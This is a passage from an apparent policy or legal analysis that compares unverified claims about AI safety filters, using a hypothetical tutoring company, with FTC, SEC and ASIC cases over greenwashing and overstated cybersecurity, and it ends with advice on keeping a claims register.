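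The tutoring company's claim is false because the jailbreak filter was never set, and unsupported because nobody checked. If a former colleague had set both filters on all three routes and the company had still published without checking, the claim would have been true but unsupported. If the company had exported its settings and tested every route before publishing, it would have had good evidence at the start, but the claim would have become false if someone switched off a filter a month later.

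Evidence that a company gathers after making a claim has only limited value against a charge that the claim lacked support. Pfizer began a proper test of Un-Burn after the FTC had started its case. The commissioners held that the test could not serve as a defense even if it showed that the product worked, because Pfizer had already sold Un-Burn without knowing whether it did. Under the 1984 statement, which is somewhat more lenient, the FTC may consider later evidence when it decides whether to sue, whether the original evidence was adequate, and how broad an order should be. If the later evidence proves that the claim was true, the FTC often considers a complaint inappropriate. When the charge is that the claim was false, the date of the evidence doesn't matter.

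The distinction also affects what critics can fairly say. A reporter who asks the tutoring company for evidence and gets only the vendor's brochure can write that the company has not supported its claim. To call the claim false, the reporter would need evidence that a filter was off, such as an export or a convincing set of tests.

The FTC can demand the evidence. It sends individual companies nonpublic requests for their substantiation, and can make these compulsory.

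## What environmental claims cases teach

Companies have long advertised environmental benefits that a product could have, or that someone else supplied, as though the product already had them. Regulators have written rules against such claims and won cases over them. Some of these rules also fit an AI filter that a vendor offers but a deployer never sets up, while others fit poorly.

### Recyclable, refillable and filtered

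The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), usually called the Green Guides, explain how the agency thinks reasonable consumers understand words such as "recyclable". The guides are not binding, so the FTC still has to prove deception. They cover sales to businesses as well as to consumers.

A company can call a package "recyclable" without qualification only if recycling facilities are available to a "substantial majority" of consumers or communities where it sells the package. The FTC defines that as at least 60%. Below 60%, the company has to disclose the limit, and the disclosure should be stronger the fewer people have access. "Recyclable where facilities exist" is too weak because it doesn't disclose that many consumers have no access to a facility.

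The 60% threshold for "recyclable" claims should not be applied to filters, because "recyclable" describes what can happen to a package after the customer has finished with it, while a claim about filtering describes what the company has already done. Under that threshold, the tutoring company, whose content filter runs in 70% of conversations, could say "we filter conversations" without mentioning the other 12,000 a day. The FTC is much stricter about claims that a company has already done something. A company can say a product is "made with renewable energy" only if such energy powered "all, or virtually all" of the significant manufacturing processes, or if the company bought certificates to match the rest. A clothing company that buys wind power for half of its energy cannot advertise its clothes as "made with wind power".

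"We filter conversations" is also a claim about what a company does. Under the matching rule, a company can make it without qualification only if the filter runs on all, or virtually all, of the conversations its audience would expect it to cover. The comparison works well because a deployer controls its filters and can measure their coverage, much as a manufacturer controls and can measure its energy supply. If its filter ran on 70% of those conversations, the tutoring company would have to name the route or give the percentage.

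The FTC ignores "minor, incidental components", such as the cap on a recycled bottle, unless they seriously undermine the advertised benefit. The company might argue that its backup model qualifies because it handles only 10% of conversations, but students who reach that model get no filter at all.

The FTC also considers a claim's audience. If a company sells a container only in Missouri, the FTC looks at whether people in Missouri can recycle it. By the same logic, a claim on the phone app's download page should be judged by coverage in the app, which is 0%.

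The closest example to the jailbreak filter is a container labeled "refillable three times". The manufacturer can refill it, and the container would survive refilling, but customers have no way to return it. The FTC considers the label deceptive. The tutoring company's vendor likewise has a working jailbreak filter that the tutor could use, but nobody connected it. The rule for safeguards should arguably be stricter, because a customer with an empty container will soon find there is nowhere to send it, while a parent may never find out that a filter is missing.

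### Certificates and seals

Once electricity enters the grid, nobody can tell whether it came from a solar panel or a coal plant. US companies therefore trade renewable energy certificates, which carry the right to describe a given amount of electricity as renewable. The US Environmental Protection Agency advises organizations to make sure they hold that right before claiming to use green power.

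The FTC gives the example of a toy manufacturer that has solar panels on its roof but sells renewable energy certificates for all the power they generate. The manufacturer cannot call its plant "100% solar-powered", even if it uses the electricity from the panels. It also cannot advertise that it "hosts" a renewable power facility. That claim is literally true, but consumers would probably think the company used renewable power. It could say that it generates renewable energy and sells all of it to others.

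Similarly, a company should not advertise its connection to a safeguard if readers will wrongly infer that the safeguard protects them. On a page for parents, "Our AI vendor offers jailbreak filters" misleads in the same way as the "hosts" claim.

The rest of the comparison is weaker. Certificates stop two companies from claiming the same clean electricity, but a vendor can run one filter for a thousand deployers, and all of them can truthfully claim it. A manufacturer that uses only fossil fuel can also claim to use renewable energy if it buys enough certificates, because it makes little difference to the climate which factory the clean electricity reaches. But it matters a great deal to a student which conversations a filter checks, so if the tutoring company paid for 40,000 filtered conversations a day and filtered none, the purchase would not support any claim to parents.

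An advertiser that uses a seal of approval still needs evidence for whatever the seal conveys. In one of the FTC's examples, a lighting manufacturer prints the seal of the "EcoFriendly Building Association" in a brochure. The manufacturer is a member, but the association has never evaluated its lights, so the seal is deceptive unless the brochure clearly explains this.

This rule applies to AI almost unchanged. A vendor's "partner" badge, or the logo of a safety alliance, should not suggest that someone checked the tutor's filters unless someone did. The main difference is how long the check stays useful. The next can of paint from a factory will probably be much the same as the one a certifier tested, but an engineer can turn off a filter the day after an inspection. A seal for a safeguard therefore needs a date and a list of the routes it covers.

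### WisdomTree and the data it did not buy

In October 2024, WisdomTree, a New York investment firm, agreed to pay $4 million to settle a case brought by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's findings are in *In the Matter of WisdomTree Asset Management, Inc* (2024).

In March 2020, WisdomTree turned three of its exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares, into environmental, social and governance (ESG) funds. They held about $138 million at the end of that month. According to their prospectuses, the funds excluded companies involved in fossil fuels or tobacco "regardless of revenue measures", so even a small involvement should have ruled a company out. WisdomTree had also told the funds' trustees that it would screen out companies with "any involvement".

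The screening relied on data from outside suppliers. The main supplier sold its data on fossil fuel companies as five separate sets. WisdomTree bought the sets on thermal coal, oil sands and Arctic exploration, but not those on shale or on oil and gas in general.

Shortly before the launch, WisdomTree learned that these data sets missed some companies, so it added a second supplier's list of energy companies. That supplier classified companies by their main business, so a company that piped natural gas to homes could count as a utility and pass the screen. If the first supplier had no research on a company, WisdomTree's model treated it as eligible unless it was on the second supplier's list.

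One fund therefore held a freight railroad that hauled coal and crude oil, and another held a major natural gas distributor for more than three years. The tobacco data also missed some retailers that made less than 10% of their revenue from tobacco. When the supplier improved its research in mid-2020, WisdomTree's model flagged 35 of the funds' holdings for sale. The SEC did not calculate what share of the funds' money was in companies they should have excluded. The 35 holdings give some idea of the scale, but only for tobacco.

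By about September 2020, WisdomTree knew from preparing its own reports that the funds held companies involved in fossil fuels. It did not correct the prospectuses until November 2022, after an SEC examination. It then narrowed the promise by defining fossil fuel activities as the three covered by the data sets it had bought.

The SEC found that WisdomTree had misled investors and trustees and had no written procedures for the screening. The main violations required only negligence, so the SEC did not need to show that anyone meant to deceive. WisdomTree settled without admitting or denying the findings.

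The shale and oil-and-gas data sets closely resemble safeguards that a vendor offers and a deployer never switches on. Accepting companies that nobody had researched resembles a filter that fails open. A company that promises to exclude a category of harm must therefore check that its settings cover the whole category and find out what happens to anything the vendor has not classified. A tutoring company that promised to block "all harmful content" but switched on only three of its vendor's five filters would repeat WisdomTree's mistake.

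Caution is warranted because US law holds investment advisers to stricter duties than ordinary advertisers, and because WisdomTree's promise was unusually absolute. A deployer that promised only to "help reduce" harmful content would have more room to argue.

### Vanguard and the unscreened three-quarters

Four weeks earlier, the Federal Court of Australia had ordered Vanguard Investments Australia, part of one of the world's largest investment groups, to pay A$12.9 million. ASIC (2024), the regulator that brought the case, called this the highest penalty yet for greenwashing. The judgment in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024) includes a figure for how much of the fund the screening missed.

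The case concerned an "Ethically Conscious" bond fund that Vanguard launched in August 2018. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The fund followed an index, or list of bonds, that Bloomberg had designed at Vanguard's request, and a research firm, MSCI, did the ethical screening. In a press release, an interview and a presentation, Vanguard conveyed that the fund held only bonds that had passed this screening. But MSCI mainly screened borrowers that were companies, and usually only those listed on a stock exchange.

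Vanguard and ASIC agreed on how much of the fund nobody had screened as of mid-February 2021.

| Part of the fund | Unscreened share by market value |
|---|---|
| Company bonds | 6.4% |
| Government-related bonds | 56.3% |
| Securitized bonds, backed by pools of loans | 81.6% |
| Whole fund | 74% |

The screening covered 26% of the fund. The unscreened share is so high largely because it includes treasuries, the bonds that national governments issue, which MSCI did not screen at all. A filter's coverage is calculated the same way, using conversations instead of money.

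An unscreened bond may still meet a fund's ethical criteria. Vanguard's fund held at least 23 securities, from 12 issuers, that violated its criteria, a much smaller problem than the unscreened share of 74% might suggest. Most of the tutoring company's unfiltered conversations are probably harmless too, but the company promised to filter all of them.

Vanguard had received several warnings. In July 2018, before the launch, MSCI told a senior manager that the screening would not apply to treasuries or securitized bonds. In August, an industry body considering the fund for certification estimated that the screening covered only 15 to 16% of the fund, and concluded that its disclosure document described the strategy inaccurately. A Vanguard analyst replied that the figure was 48%. Vanguard issued its press release a week later.

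In October, the same analyst noticed that Bloomberg's fact sheet wrongly listed treasuries as screened. The manager asked Bloomberg to correct the sheet because it was misleading, but Vanguard's own press release stayed online.

Justice O'Bryan found that Vanguard had been reckless about the accuracy of the press release, interview and presentation. He inferred that promoting the fund had taken priority over describing it accurately. He did not find recklessness in the disclosure statements or on the website, where Vanguard had claimed only that companies' securities were screened. ASIC had argued that Vanguard also promised in these to screen every security, but ASIC lost on that point.

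Even the narrower claim was misleading, because the screening missed some companies, including most unlisted ones. The team that knew most about the screening did not maintain the disclosure statements, and Vanguard had no formal procedure for reporting such problems.

The judge imposed A$9 million of the penalty for the 12 disclosure statements, although Vanguard had worded them more carefully than the press release. He had reduced the penalties by 25% because Vanguard cooperated with ASIC after reporting the problem itself. The total was still more than 12 times the fund's revenue of about A$1 million from 2018 to 2020. Vanguard also had to display a notice headed "Notification of Misconduct by Vanguard" on its website for a year.

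ASIC argued that investors were harmed because they lost the chance to invest according to their values, not because they lost money. Vanguard argued that its claims had mattered little, since withdrawals did not noticeably rise after it disclosed the problem. The judge disagreed, because a decision to sell depends on things that don't affect a decision to buy, such as the tax on selling. If a tutoring company argued that schools had kept using its product after learning that the jailbreak filter was off, it could expect a similar answer, because changing tutors in the middle of a school year is a different decision from choosing one.

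When a vendor, certifier or customer reports a gap in an AI safeguard, the report has to reach someone who can change the public claim. This lesson from environmental cases carries over well because AI companies also divide the work between people who know the settings and people who write the claims.

The comparison with bond screening is inexact in other ways too. Investors can look through a fund's holdings, and one potential investor asked Vanguard why it held securities that seemed related to fossil fuels. Parents have no comparable list of the tutor's conversations. A screener can also research a bond issuer once and rely on the result for some time, whereas a filter has to judge every new message. Running the filter on every message would therefore guarantee less about the tutor than screening every issuer would about the fund.

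### The EU's bans on vague claims and labels

*Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) amends the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. It adds several environmental claims to a list of practices that are always unlawful, so an authority does not have to show that the claim would affect a consumer's decision. The table applies four of these bans to safeguards.

| What the EU bans | Environmental example | Matching rule for safeguards | How well it fits |
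|---|---|---|---|
| A generic claim without recognized excellent performance | "Eco-friendly" | Don't say "safe AI" without naming the safeguards beside it | Partly, as filters have no official ecolabel |
| A claim about the whole product that is true of only part | "Made with recycled material" when only the packaging is | Don't say "our tutor is filtered" when only the website is | Well |
| A sustainability label without independent certification or public backing | A company's own green badge | Don't invent a "Safe AI" badge | Well, if a suitable certifier exists |
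| A legal requirement presented as a special feature | Advertising the absence of a chemical that is already illegal | Don't boast of a safeguard that every competitor must have | Well, but only where the law requires the safeguard |

A company can avoid the ban on generic claims by making the claim specific, in clear and prominent terms, on the same package, advertisement or web page. "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, but it is specific to say that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), which is not binding, adds that a company with no room to explain a claim should generally not make it. The tutoring company could follow this rule by listing which filters run, and where, directly beside the words "safe AI tutoring".

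Otherwise, the company needs to show recognized excellent performance, for example with the EU Ecolabel or the top class on an official energy label. Nothing comparable exists for filters, so this part of the rule cannot be applied to them. If regulators copied it anyway, a company could not call even a well-protected tutor safe without further explanation.

The certification scheme behind a label must publish its terms and be open to every company that can meet them. A third party must monitor compliance, and the scheme must provide for withdrawing the label from companies that break the rules. According to the European Commission, a company can own a scheme and display its label but cannot monitor compliance itself. An AI vendor could likewise award badges to deployers that switch on its filters, as long as an outside body checked their settings.

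These rules apply only to marketing aimed at consumers, and an ordinary claim about an AI filter is not an environmental claim. An "ethical AI" badge might come closer to being covered, because the directive's definition of a sustainability label includes social characteristics such as human rights and ethical commitments.

Another part of the directive, which may be more directly relevant, bans companies from hiding that a software update will make a digital service worse to use. If the tutoring company moved to a new model version knowing that this would switch off its content filter, a regulator could try to use that ban. It is unclear whether losing a filter that students never notice would count as making the service worse to use.

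EU countries had to apply the new rules from September 27, 2026, and existing labels got no extra time. However, a directive generally binds companies only through national law, and many countries were late passing theirs. Mondaq's *EU Commission Pushes for Transposition of the EmpCo Directive on Environmental Claims* reports that the Commission sent formal notices to 20 of the 27 member states on May 28, 2026, for failing to report complete national measures. France was still behind schedule on June 12, according to CosmeticOBS, while PwC Italy reports that Italy had adopted its law by decree. The new bans may therefore have started later in some countries, although the older rules against misleading consumers apply throughout the EU.

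### What the comparison cannot supply

Environmental regulators took decades to develop rules this detailed. The FTC issued the Green Guides in 1992 and revised them in 1996, 1998 and 2012. The 1998 version already required recycling programs to reach a "substantial majority" of people, and the 2012 version sets the minimum at 60%. In April 2023 the agency was collecting comments, including Ocean Conservancy's *Green Guides Review, Matter No. P954501* (2023), on another revision, but the 2012 guides were still in force in July 2026.

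No accepted threshold of this kind exists for filters, and choosing one would be hard before people agree on what to count. The tutoring company's content filter covers 70% of conversations, one route out of three, and none of the phone app's conversations. It would pass a 60% threshold on the first measure and fail on the other two.

Coverage also doesn't measure how well a filter works. Under the Green Guides, companies should not advertise negligible benefits. In the FTC's example, a manufacturer raises the recycled fiber in a rug from 2% to 3% and advertises "50% more recycled content". The claim is arithmetically correct but deceptive because it suggests a significant improvement. A similar claim about a filter that went from blocking 2% of harmful messages to 3% should be treated the same way. It is much less clear how to treat claims about a filter that blocks half of them, and regulators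 have no long record of filter cases to consult.

The missing threshold makes no difference for the jailbreak filter, which has zero coverage by any count. It matters more for a company that wants to know whether it must mention the 5% of conversations its filter doesn't cover. The FTC always lets a company qualify a "recyclable" claim by stating the percentage of people or communities with access to recycling. A deployer can likewise publish its filter's coverage, the date, and what it counted.

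## What cases over overstated security teach

Cybersecurity is a closer comparison than bonds or recycling, because its safeguards are also software that somebody has to set up and keep running. It also has a longer record of cases than AI filters. By June 2024 the FTC had brought 47 cases over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices (Messieh, 2024, *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*). Companies often settle, so in many cases the only detailed account is the regulator's, which no court has tested.

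### GoDaddy and the missing alarms

GoDaddy hosts websites for about five million customers, many of them small businesses. In September 2020 it promised "award-winning security" on its hosting page, from a team that was "on the job 24/7". In a marketing email used in 2017, 2018 and 2021, it told customers that the team monitored their sites around the clock.

The FTC disputed GoDaddy's claims about monitoring but not its awards. According to the FTC's *GoDaddy Complaint*, GoDaddy had software that gathered some of its servers' activity logs in one place, but nobody set it up to raise an alarm until spring 2020. Before that, staff occasionally looked through logs by hand. Two years after the alarms were set up, they still did not cover all the servers that customers' sites shared. Much like the tutoring company with its jailbreak filter, GoDaddy had a tool and advertised the protection, but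 had not configured the part that would have provided it.

The FTC alleged that GoDaddy also did not require multi-factor login for employees with administrative access until after it discovered a breach in March 2020. Multi-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. GoDaddy kept some logs for only seven days, although its own policy required a year. In September 2020, its main equipment inventory covered about 15,000 of the roughly 450,000 devices it eventually found, or about 3%.

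An attacker got into GoDaddy's shared servers in October 2019 and stayed for six months without setting off any alarm. GoDaddy investigated only because an intruder, possibly a different one, took its home page offline. The security firm it hired found malicious files that had recorded the logins of about 28,000 customers and 199 employees. The employees' logins needed only a password, so the attacker could use them to change the servers' settings.

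Customers alerted GoDaddy to the next two breaches. In November 2021 an attacker requested data on 1.2 million customers, and GoDaddy's logs were too sparse to show which data the attacker had obtained about each one. In December 2022 the first attacker apparently returned, using a file that GoDaddy had overlooked in its 2020 cleanup.

The FTC announced its case against GoDaddy in January 2025 and made the order final later that year by a 3–0 vote. The order bars GoDaddy from misrepresenting its security and requires it to set up a full security program. The company must also hire an outside assessor to review the program every two years for 20 years, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Brings Enforcement Action Against GoDaddy for Cybersecurity Failures*. ZwillGen, another law firm, lists more specific duties, including requiring multi-factor login for all employees and contractors who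 can access the hosting service and testing the safeguards at least once a year. GoDaddy must also report breaches that compromise customers' information, and has ten days to do so, according to CPO Magazine.

The FTC alleged that GoDaddy's advertisements, taken together, implied "reasonable and appropriate measures" against intruders. "Award-winning security" alone might have passed as puffery, but the advertisements also described constant monitoring. The FTC separately charged the weak security itself as an unfair practice. The order addresses both charges, so a company that had only made a false claim on its website might face a lighter order.

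### Henry Schein and the supplier's "encryption"

Henry Schein Practice Solutions sells Dentrix, a program that dentists use to run their practices. For two years it advertised that one version, Dentrix G5, encrypted patients' records and helped dentists meet data protection rules. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it.

The promotional statements quoted in the FTC's complaint include one from a dental magazine interview, which contrasted Dentrix G5 with earlier versions that had relied on Microsoft safeguards. Those safeguards were "rarely activated by default" and left data at risk if a practice failed to turn them on. The interview was right about the defaults, but the problem was with the protection Dentrix G5 offered instead.

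Dentrix G5 masked data with a method from its database supplier that was simpler than the standard the US government recommends. In June 2013 US-CERT, a government team that published warnings about software flaws, called the method a "weak obfuscation algorithm", and the supplier agreed to rename the feature "Data Camouflage". Schein kept telling dentists that the software encrypted their data, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. The FTC alleged that the company knew about the weaker method.

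The mistake could have had legal consequences for dentists as well as patients. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a practice that loses properly encrypted records does not have to notify the patients. A dentist who believed the advertisements might therefore have failed to report a stolen computer to patients when the law required it. The case began when an outside researcher found the weakness and a privacy blogger complained to the FTC, as the blogger recounts in *Henry Schein settles FTC charges it misled customers about encryption* (2016).

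Schein agreed to pay $250,000 and to tell every customer who had bought Dentrix G5 during that period that it did not provide industry-standard encryption. Ropes & Gray's *FTC’s Proposed Settlement with Dental Practice Software Provider* (2016) notes that Schein did not admit the allegations. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Settles with Software Provider Over Encryption Claims*, this was the first time the FTC had required a payment over marketing claims about data security.

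A deployer can often rely on its vendor's description of a filter, but the description may change. If a vendor renames its "jailbreak filter" to "prompt risk score", someone at the tutoring company has to notice and ask why. Schein's supplier had, in effect, withdrawn the word "encryption", and Schein could hardly cite the supplier to justify using the word after that.

### Zoom and who held the keys

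From at least 2016, the video meeting company Zoom advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a meeting hold the keys, so the company carrying the call cannot listen in. Zoom made the claim on its website, in its app, in blog posts and in replies to customers who asked about security, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2020).

The FTC alleged that Zoom kept the encryption keys and could therefore get into its customers' meetings. By default, Zoom encrypted calls only on their way to and from its servers, which the FTC described as a lower level of security than the company had promised. LexBlog's *FTC Announces Settlement with Zoom Regarding Data Security Practices* (2020) explains that the allegation did not cover meetings that customers hosted on their own servers. Zoom's claim was accurate for those meetings but false for the ones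 on Zoom's servers, which most people used.

The FTC alleged that Zoom told customers it encrypted meeting recordings as soon as meetings ended, but left some on its servers for up to 60 days before encrypting them, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2020). The tutoring company would have a similar problem if it advertised that it deletes students' conversations immediately while its vendor kept copies for a month.

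Reports about Zoom's default encryption appeared in April 2020, when the pandemic had raised its number of users from 10 million to 300 million in about four months. That month, Zoom acknowledged that most of its service could not provide end-to-end encryption. It began offering end-to-end encryption in a technical preview in October, according to Bradbury's *FTC finalizes settlement with Zoom*. Zoom could have removed the two-word claim from its website in minutes, but it took about six months after the admission to offer the feature.

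Zoom settled without admitting or denying the allegations, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The order required a security program with outside assessments and banned further misrepresentations, with a penalty of up to $43,280 for each violation. The FTC's commissioners approved it 3 to 2. The majority thought these terms would make Zoom put privacy and security first. Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter dissented, arguing that the settlement did nothing for the users Zoom had allegedly misled and too little to hold the company accountable. They had a point about the users, since a promise of better security later did nothing for someone who had chosen Zoom for a confidential meeting in 2019.

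### Georgia Tech's score for a system that did not exist

Universities that do research for the US Defense Department have to protect the information it gives them and, as a condition of receiving contracts, report a score for how well they do so. In December 2020 the Georgia Institute of Technology and its contracting arm reported a score of 98 out of 110 for the whole campus.

The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024) alleges that Georgia Tech had no campus-wide computer system for the score to describe. Former employees called the system behind the score "fictitious" or "virtual". The government also alleged that the Astrolavos Lab, a cybersecurity lab that held sensitive military information, had never calculated its own score and ran no antivirus software until December 2021. The department's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of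 Technology* adds that the university violated its own policies by approving the lab's refusal to install the software, which it did to satisfy the professor in charge.

A senior manager in the contracting office had warned that the score would be "misleading" because officials would take it for the university's overall score. The FTC applies the same reasoning to advertisements. The manager later told investigators that the university went ahead because "they wanted the money."

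Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, two members of the university's cybersecurity team, started the case in 2022 by suing under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment and keep a share of any money recovered. The government took over part of their case in 2024. Under this law, a false statement counts as "knowing" if the speaker deliberately avoided learning the truth or recklessly disregarded it, so an organization cannot protect itself by never checking whether its statements are true.

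Georgia Tech's contracting arm agreed in 2025 to pay $875,000, of which Craig and Koza received $201,250, or 23%. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* describes the claims as allegations only, with no finding of liability. The sum was small for a case of this kind. Mondaq's *Georgia Tech Settles Cybersecurity Whistleblower Suit for $875K* puts the two contracts at about $31.2 million, and because the law triples damages, they could have exceeded $90 million. Georgia Tech had argued that the security rules did not apply to these contracts. It had also "worked hard to educate" the department, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025). The low settlement suggests the defense had some force, though the government may also have had other reasons to settle.

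The AI equivalent is a test result from a system that no customer uses. Suppose the tutoring company builds a demonstration copy with both filters on, runs 300 harmful prompts through it, and sends the perfect score to a school district. The score would be genuine, but it would come from a copy that no student would use.

### Travelers and the signed form

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for cover against cyberattacks. Its chief executive had to sign a form headed "Multi-Factor Authentication Attestation", according to JD Supra's (2022) account of the insurer's complaint. Travelers alleged that ICS had said it protected access to its systems with multi-factor login. Travelers issued a $1 million policy in April 2022.

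In May criminals attacked ICS with ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until they pay. It was apparently the company's second such attack in two years (Reed Smith, 2022). Travelers alleged that its investigation found multi-factor login only on the firewall, the barrier between a company's network and the internet, and not on the server or other systems, according to the British law firm Browne Jacobson.

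Travelers sued in July to rescind the policy, which means canceling it as though it had never existed. It argued that it would not have insured ICS if it had known the facts. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) described the lawsuit as possibly one of the first of its kind. ICS agreed to the rescission within seven weeks. Insurance Journal (2022) reported in August that the two companies had jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", and that ICS had given up any cover for past, present or future losses.

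No judge decided whether the form was false, or whether the chief executive knew what the firewall protected. Any false answer could have been an honest mistake. The IT department might have said yes when asked whether the company had multi-factor login, and the chief executive might then have signed. The tutoring company could make the same mistake on a school district's questionnaire.

The case also shows that a false security statement can be costly even if no regulator acts. ICS paid no fine, but it lost its insurance when it had a loss to claim.

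### SolarWinds and the case for caution

The best evidence on the other side comes from the SEC's lawsuit against SolarWinds, whose software other organizations use to manage their networks. In a "Security Statement" on its website, SolarWinds said it required strong passwords and gave employees only the access their jobs needed. The SEC alleged that employees had described weak passwords and overly broad access in internal messages and presentations. In December 2020, it became public that hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

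In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He considered the statements about security in the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts too general for an investor to rely on. He also dismissed the claims over its warnings to investors about cyber risks and its first reports of the attack, and rejected the SEC's argument that poor cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls.

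The judge let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and if employees had written those things about passwords and access, the statement misled its readers. SolarWinds objected that it had written the page for customers, but the judge reasoned that investors could also read a public website. The ruling allowed the SEC to try to prove that the statement was false, but did not establish that it was.

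The SEC and the defendants, SolarWinds and Timothy G. Brown, announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025), but in November they asked the court to end the case instead. The SEC dismissed it with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same charges again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) explains the decision only as an exercise of the agency's discretion, and adds that it does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case.

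The Record's *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit* reports that SolarWinds called the outcome a "welcome vindication". Outside lawyers were less sure what it meant. Freshfields' *SEC Seeks Dismissal of Cybersecurity Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds* suggests that the SEC's new leadership may have changed its priorities, felt that companies had too little notice that it would bring such cases, or both. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) points out that the joint request also refers to the 2024 ruling. The ruling may explain why the SEC lost interest in the case as a whole, but it cannot fully explain why the agency dropped the one fraud claim the judge had allowed.

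Security professionals had a broader objection to the lawsuit, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. They feared that regulators would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments, and that people in Brown's position would then stop writing down what was wrong. This worry is also serious for AI safeguards. An engineer who completes an inventory of the tutoring company's filters produces a document showing that the claims on the company's website are false, and a nervous lawyer might prefer that nobody had started the inventory.

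However, the surviving claim was narrower than the objection suggests. It depended on the difference between what employees had allegedly written internally and what the company had published. A company can keep a candid list of its weaknesses without deceiving anyone, as long as its public page does not deny them. If the tutoring company corrects its website on the day it receives the inventory, the inventory becomes evidence that it acted promptly. Regulators could preserve some of the incentive to look for weaknesses by treating such records leniently when a company has acted on them.

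### What the cases have in common

| Organization | What it stated | What was allegedly in place | What exposed the gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | Constant monitoring and "award-winning security" | No alarms until 2020, and passwords alone for administrators | An outage and customers' inquiries after breaches | Security program with outside assessments |
| Henry Schein | Industry-standard encryption | A supplier's weaker masking | A researcher and a blogger | $250,000 and notices to customers |
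| Zoom | End-to-end encryption | Encryption to which Zoom held the keys | Public reports | Security program with outside assessments |
| Georgia Tech | A security score of 98 for the campus | No campus-wide system | Two employees | $875,000 |
| ICS | Multi-factor login | Multi-factor login on the firewall only | A ransomware attack | Insurance void |
| SolarWinds | Strong passwords and limited access | Weak passwords and broad access | A breach | SEC dropped the case |

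Most of these statements were specific enough to check. An engineer can test whether a system matches terms like "end-to-end", "98" and "multi-factor". The difference between specific and general statements is clearest in SolarWinds, where the judge dismissed the claims over the company's general assurances and kept the one over its detailed statement. Unfortunately, this means a company can lower its legal risk by being vague. But vagueness is not a reliable defense, at least with consumers, since the FTC inferred a promise of reasonable security from GoDaddy's slogan and some talk of monitoring.

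The checks that would have exposed the problem would mostly have taken little effort. Someone could have asked who held the keys at Zoom, which computers the score described at Georgia Tech, and which systems asked for a second proof of identity at ICS. One conversation with the right engineer would probably have answered each question. Fixing the problem could take much longer. The FTC maintained that GoDaddy could have used "well-known and low-cost" methods, but the company needed much of 2020 and 2021 just to complete its list of devices. A company that finds a gap like that has to change its advertising long before it can finish the repairs.

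Several of the organizations also had a warning. US-CERT published its criticism of the masking in Dentrix G5, and a manager at Georgia Tech objected to the score. GoDaddy had the clearest warning, a six-month intrusion that its monitoring had missed, yet it reused the email about round-the-clock monitoring in 2021. When a claim stays up after a warning like these, an honest misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation.

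The FTC ordered outside assessments for GoDaddy and Zoom, where it objected to the companies' practices as well as their advertising, but not for Henry Schein. Outside assessors are useful because a company that has misdescribed its safeguards may also misdescribe its repairs, or even fabricate evidence. In October 2026 the FTC sued Dmitry Belkin and his companies, which sold protection to victims of "sextortion", or blackmail over sexual images. CyberScoop's *FTC says ‘sextortion’ protection companies deceived customers about services* (2026) reports the FTC's allegation that they routinely failed to deliver the services and generated fake evidence.

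By themselves, assessments every two years would be a weak check on an AI filter. If an engineer at the tutoring company switched off a filter the day after an assessor left, about 29 million conversations would take place without it before the next visit. A duty like GoDaddy's to test its own safeguards every year would halve that number, which would still be far too high. An order about filters would need to require something closer to continuous logs, with the assessor checking that the logs are complete.

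Four of the six cases, counting SolarWinds, came to light through a breach or a whistleblower, and outsiders exposed the other two. None began with a company checking its own claim and reporting the result, partly because a company that quietly corrects a false claim never becomes a case. The cases therefore cannot show how common false security claims are.

The consequences also came late. GoDaddy's order became final more than five years after the first intruder got in. In November 2026, three US states announced a settlement of up to $10 million over a medical data breach from March 2023 that affected 13.3 million people, according to Law360's *Medical IT Co. Makes Data Breach Deal With Conn., Mich., NJ*. (The states accused the companies of failing to protect the data, which is a different charge from advertising protection they lacked.)

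A missing AI filter would probably be harder to discover than most of these gaps. GoDaddy's customers noticed when their websites started sending visitors to pornography, and ICS could hardly overlook locked files. But a student who talks the tutor into explaining something dangerous has little reason to report it, and the conversation looks like any other in the company's traffic figures.

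## Writing a safeguard claim and keeping it true

Customers are unlikely to notice that an advertised filter is missing, so the company has to catch the mistake itself. It can keep a claims register, a list that ties each statement about a safeguard to the setting that makes it true. A small company can use a shared spreadsheet and require every claim to have a row in it before publication.

### One sentence for each safeguard

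Each safeguard should get its own sentence stating what it does, where it runs and what it does not cover. Limits that don't fit can go in the next sentence, in the same type size. The tutoring company put two filters into one phrase, so it cannot withdraw one without rewriting the claim for both.

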